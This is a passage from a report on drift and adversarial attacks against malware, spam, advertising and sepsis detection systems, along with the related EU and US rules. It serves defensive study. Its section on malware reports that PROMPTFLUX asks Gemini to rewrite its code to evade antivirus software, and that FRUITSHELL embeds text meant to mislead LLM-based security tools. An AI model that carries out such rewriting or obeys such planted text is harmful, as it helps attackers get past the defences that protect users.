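An added feature can raise one of these maxima but cannot lower it. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1, b is 0, and a malware file has two features with values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). The maxima are 0.9 and 0.4, so the score is 2.2. Adding a harmless feature with values (0.1, 0.3) leaves the score unchanged. If the detector used averages instead, the same addition would lower the score from 1.35 to 1.07, and more such additions would lower it further.

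The text encoder also helps with drift. Most Android detectors use a fixed list of features chosen at training time, but 85% of the distinct features in Hypercube's test period never occurred in the training year. MalSets can encode feature names that were not in its training data. Removing the fixed list raised its F1 score from 35.0% to 38.4% and reduced the share of malware subject to the conflict with harmless apps from 32% to 3%.

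Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro trained MalSets and competing models on apps from 2021, updated them with 400 labels a month and tested them over the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. The table compares four designs with and without the monotone restriction.

| Design | F1, unrestricted | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 38.1% | 23.9% |
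| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |

They attacked every month's detectors in five ways, using up to 100 transplanted fragments per file. No attack succeeded against a monotone detector. APG, which had full access to each month's model, succeeded at least 96% of the time against each of the four unrestricted detectors. The monotone detectors' guarantee holds after every update, including those from ordinary active learning, because it comes from the form of the model and not from the training data.

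MalSets still scores almost ten points of F1 lower than its unrestricted version. The guarantee also covers only added features, so an attacker who hides or removes malicious features can lower the score. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro leave such attacks out. They also warn that the restriction does not stop poisoning. An attacker could add features typical of malware to harmless apps, so that the detector learns to give those features less weight.

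### When disguised files enter the training data

In most of these experiments, disguised files reach the training data only when the defender creates them. In practice, some of the malware that analysts label will already be disguised. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro therefore tested an attacker who had access to each month's detector and used APG to disguise all new malware. The disguised files replaced the originals in active learning. In one version, the attacker stopped modifying a file as soon as the detector classified it as harmless. In the other, the attacker continued until the detector's confidence was also high enough that the file would not be selected for labelling.

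| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, attacker stops at evasion | F1, attacker also avoids labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LightGBM | 38.1% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 43.6% | 32.3% | 34.1% |
| MalSets, unrestricted | 48.1% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| MalSets, monotone | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

Training on labelled, disguised files made some detectors much harder to evade. For the unrestricted version of MalSets, attack success was 96.5% when disguised files were kept out of the training data and 24.5% when they were included. The detector had not been deliberately hardened, and the attacker responded to every update. This result is encouraging for robust active learning, which deliberately adds such files to the training data, though APG is a weaker attack than the one McFadden and colleagues developed. DREBIN learned nothing useful from the disguised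 files and eventually detected no malware.

The unrestricted MalSets lost another six points when attackers avoided the analysts, because analysts seldom labeled the files it misclassified most confidently. DRMD showed no such loss, so the effect depends on the detector.

The choice between the two versions of MalSets depends on how much malware is well disguised. With no attacks, the unrestricted version leads by almost ten F1 points. When a well-informed attacker disguises every file, the monotone version leads by two to eight. Linear interpolation between these extremes, which is only a rough guide for F1 scores, suggests that the versions perform equally when somewhere between 55% and 85% of malware is disguised. Few attackers have full access to a detector, so a defender who expects mostly ordinary malware would do worse with the monotone version, unless even rare evasions are very harmful.

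### Comparing scores between studies

Robust active learning reaches an F1 score of 49.0% and monotone MalSets reaches 38.4%, both using Hypercube with 400 labels a month, but most of this gap comes from differences between the tests. With ordinary active learning and no attack, the seven detectors that appear in both studies average 49.8% in McFadden and colleagues' experiment and about 36% in the MalSets experiment. The MalSets test leaves out the first six months after training, when detectors do best, and McFadden and colleagues include detectors trained a year later.

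A common benchmark would avoid such problems. ELSA, a European project on safe and secure AI, ran a public competition for Android malware detectors in 2025. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes the benchmark as testing resistance to changes in the features, changes in the apps themselves and drift, with a limit of 1% on false positives. Each had a separate track, so a detector could win the drift track without resisting attack, and the separate scores do not measure how well it resists attack after the data have drifted.

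*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tests drift and evasion together on more than ten years of Android apps. It compares attacks on detectors trained and tested in the same year, detectors carried forward without updates, and detectors retrained on all the data so far. The attacks, FGSM and SPSA, are general methods for altering a model's numerical inputs. They can test whether a model becomes more vulnerable as it ages, but the altered inputs may not correspond to apps that anyone could build.

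## Observation of deployed systems

In the experiments on evasion and poisoning, researchers built the attacks themselves. Accounts from companies that run filters confirm that real attackers also poison user feedback, probe defences and change tactics when a defence works. But these accounts contain few measurements, and none gives enough figures to calculate how often attackers succeeded.

### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

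Gmail users can report that the filter has wrongly marked a message as spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups tried to poison the filter's training data by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein does not reveal how Google noticed the attempts, how quickly it responded or whether the filter got worse. The article recommends three precautions without stating which of them Gmail used:

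- Limit the share of the training data that any small group of users or internet addresses can supply.
- Run each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic, and compare their outputs.
- Release a new classifier only if it correctly labels a curated set of attacks and ordinary content.

Limiting how many reports count from each account can greatly reduce spammers' share of the total, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200,000 honest users each report one message a week, while 2,000 accounts run by spammers each report 300. The spammers then supply 75% of all reports. If Google counts at most five reports per account, their share falls to just under 5%, and they would need 120,000 accounts to get back to 75%. The limit makes the attack more expensive but still possible, because criminals buy and sell accounts in bulk.

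The other two precautions are less reliable when the data drift. A new classifier should differ from the old one if spam has changed, so a difference between them does not prove poisoning. A curated test set becomes outdated unless someone keeps adding to it, and it may also miss poisoning that helps only one spammer's messages.

Spammers also evaded the filter directly. One hid the names of many reputable websites in a part of the email that Gmail did not display. These names resemble the added words in Dalvi and colleagues' model, except that they were hidden from the recipient.

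Bursztein also describes a change in attacks that had little to do with any classifier. When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, many people tried to mine it on Google's cloud computers without paying, for example by using stolen credit cards. Google had not predicted this, but it already monitored how its cloud machines used resources over time. Mining produced a very different pattern from ordinary use, and Google used that difference to curb the abuse. Google had an advantage that designers of spam filters seldom have, because miners probably could not have hidden the pattern without mining less.

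### Facebook's attack cycle

In 2011, Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described how Facebook checked 25 billion user actions a day for phishing, spam and fake accounts. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, a team of 30 people oversaw the system, which could act without asking them. Stein and colleagues divide each attack into four phases:

- **Attack:** the attack is under way and Facebook has not noticed it.
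- **Detect:** Facebook has noticed the attack and is preparing a response.
- **Defense:** the response works and the attacker has not yet noticed.
- **Mutate:** the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it.

Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases, when the attacker profits, and lengthen the last two. In one phishing attack, the attackers at first used a few stolen accounts to send messages that tricked other users into revealing their passwords. The attack grew exponentially within a couple of hours. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour and responded at once, and the number of messages fell as the owners regained their accounts. Stein and colleagues do not say whether eight hours was typical.

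They argue that speed can matter more than accuracy because damage spreads so fast. They would prefer a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If those rates apply to the affected users, responding today produces 20 false positives instead of 1,000.

Defenders prefer features that are hard for an attacker to change, even if other features predict better. Early phishing messages had predictable subject lines, so Facebook filtered them by their text. The attackers then added punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook responded with features based on internet addresses and user reports, which forced the attackers to route their traffic through networks of hijacked computers.

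This sequence is better evidence of adversarial drift than a dated collection of malware, because Facebook knew which defence it had introduced before each change. But it is one company's summary of events, without dates or counts, and it covers only the filters Facebook used.

Facebook could delay the Mutate phase by letting a suspected phisher see their own messages as if they had been sent, while hiding them from everyone else. This would withhold the accurate feedback an attacker needs to test disguises against a filter, as the automated malware attacker in the experiments did with its twenty queries.

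The other method recovers labels that are lost when a filter blocks something. Facebook exempted a small group of users from the filter's actions and checked, for instance, how often recipients rejected the requests that the filter had classified as unwanted. However, these users receive whatever the filter would have stopped.

### Google's advertising filters

Sculley, Otey and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild*, describe how Google blocked advertisements for counterfeit goods, phishing sites and other scams. Google monitored the models for drift in five ways:

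1. It tested each retrained model on labelled data that it had held back, and did not release a model that failed.
2. It tracked the distribution of the input features.
3. It tracked the distribution of the models' scores.
4. It tracked how often the system blocked advertisements.
5. It had experts label a sample of advertisements to estimate the quality of the whole system.

Only the tests on held-back data and the expert sample use labels, so only they could reveal a pure concept shift. The other three are cheaper and give a quicker warning when, for example, a broken data feed changes an input.

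When experts discovered a new kind of scam, they could write a rule by hand and deploy it within minutes. That time can't be compared with Facebook's eight hours, which ran from the start of the attack, because Sculley and colleagues do not report how long new scams went unnoticed. The handwritten rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's overall effect, and Google automatically removed those that stopped working.

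They are sceptical of filters that anticipate an opponent's best response, such as Dalvi and colleagues', because they think real attackers are hard to model accurately. They add that human reviewers make it less useful for an attacker to reverse-engineer the automated models.

Google rescaled the precision and recall values in the published graphs to protect sensitive data. Readers can therefore tell that one model outperformed another, but not how well the system worked or how many harmful advertisements either model missed.

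### Malware that queries a language model

More recent accounts describe attackers who use language models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports on PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program discovered in early June 2025 that requests new code from Google's Gemini model to evade antivirus software. One variant prompts Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour.

If malware could use Gemini to rewrite its own code every hour, drift would speed up considerably. A detector that recognizes exact sequences of code would be out of date within an hour, faster than most defenders can label a file. Rewriting would be less effective against a detector that monitors behaviour, since every version still has to contact Gemini and install itself.

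Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's computer, and its author had disabled the self-modification function in at least one version. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it and used the findings to train Gemini to refuse such requests. The report does not include how long these steps took or any measurement of whether rewritten versions evaded a detector.

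The same report lists other programs that attackers did use in real operations. A Russian government-backed group used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program queries a language model for the commands it needs to collect documents. FRUITSHELL contains fixed text meant to mislead and evade security systems built on language models, but the report does not record whether it succeeded.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) adds that attackers increasingly used AI in late 2025 and became more productive at research, deception and malware development. Faster malware development should shorten the Mutate phase of Facebook's cycle, though neither report measures this.

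### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

Drift can also disable a system without an attack. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic Systems that alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to false alarms caused by the COVID-19 pandemic.

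The patients were different, which is covariate shift. There was also concept shift, because the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis changed when many patients had a fever from COVID-19 instead.

Nurses noticed the problem before any drift detector did, as far as the published accounts show. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, report that the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, following nurses' complaints about too many alerts. They then counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's:

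| | Three weeks before first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Alerts as a share of patients | 9% | 21% |

Part of this rise occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the alert rate to only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from changes in patients' condition.

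Those alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 made many patients critically ill. Wong and colleagues found that the number of alerts rose, but they did not measure the model's accuracy, so their data do not show that it became less accurate. They point out that even correct alerts might have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

Michigan must have switched the alerts back on, since it was using them when it moved to a new version of the model in late 2024. The studies do not cover when it did so or what checks it made first.

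### Poor performance before the pandemic

The same model performed badly at Michigan even before COVID-19, so its errors in 2020 were not all due to the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

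The model's area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, so random scoring would get 0.5.

This gap may reflect different definitions of sepsis in the two evaluations rather than drift. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded alerts that came after treatment had begun. A model can thus appear to lose accuracy between development and use simply because the definition of a correct answer has changed.

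Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version on the same patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another. At these settings, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

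All four health systems collected their data immediately after installing the new version. The results are therefore little evidence of how it will perform under later drift. More than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Successful attacks that nobody counts

An operator learns of an evasion only if a victim reports it or a later check finds it. An attack that works perfectly does not show up in the filter's own statistics. Partly to address this, Google had experts check a sample of advertisements at every level of the models' scores, including those the models classified as harmless.

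Even a careful sample gives only a rough estimate when evasion is rare. Suppose the models block 6,000 harmful advertisements and pass 990,000 others. Reviewers check a random 1,000 of the passed advertisements and find two that are harmful. The best estimate is that the models missed 1,980 harmful advertisements and caught 75% of the total. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 240 to 7,100, which means the models may have caught as few as 46% or as many as 96%. These estimates also leave out any harmful advertisements that the reviewers failed to recognize.

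Companies also decide what to publish. They may withhold exact figures that could help attackers or embarrass them, and they can easily leave out failures that never became public. The sepsis case is unusually well documented, but the four studies cover one product and come largely from one research group. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan co-authored all four, and one of the letter's authors chaired the committee that switched the alerts off.

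None of these cases allows the four measurements possible in an experiment, because an operator cannot observe last year's attack on this year's system. These cases are good evidence that a type of attack or drift occurs and of how defenders respond, but weak evidence of how often attacks succeed.

### Legal duties in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to address both drift and attack. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* text, such systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoning and adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity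 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such loops as one cause of distribution shift.

Article 15 sets no numerical standard and does not mention testing for drift and attack together. But a maker who measured resistance to attack only before release would struggle to show consistent performance years later, given how quickly ordinary updates eroded the robustness of malware detectors.

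The European Commission's *Article 72* text requires makers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The data may come from the organizations that use the system. This would have mattered in the sepsis case, because the hospital's nurses noticed the problem.

The main duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight bodies.

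The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. Under the amendment, the Commission instead has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template, which leaves makers of stand-alone systems three months to use it before their main duties begin.

These duties will not cover many of the systems with the most active opponents. The act does not list spam filters as high-risk, and its entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection.

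US law addresses the narrower problem of how a manufacturer can update a medical model after approval. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2022, lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" for a device. Once the Food and Drug Administration has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another application. The agency's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan describe each change, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. For example, a plan could cover yearly retraining on data from recent patients. It would be less useful in a pandemic, because the manufacturer has to describe the changes before knowing what will go wrong.
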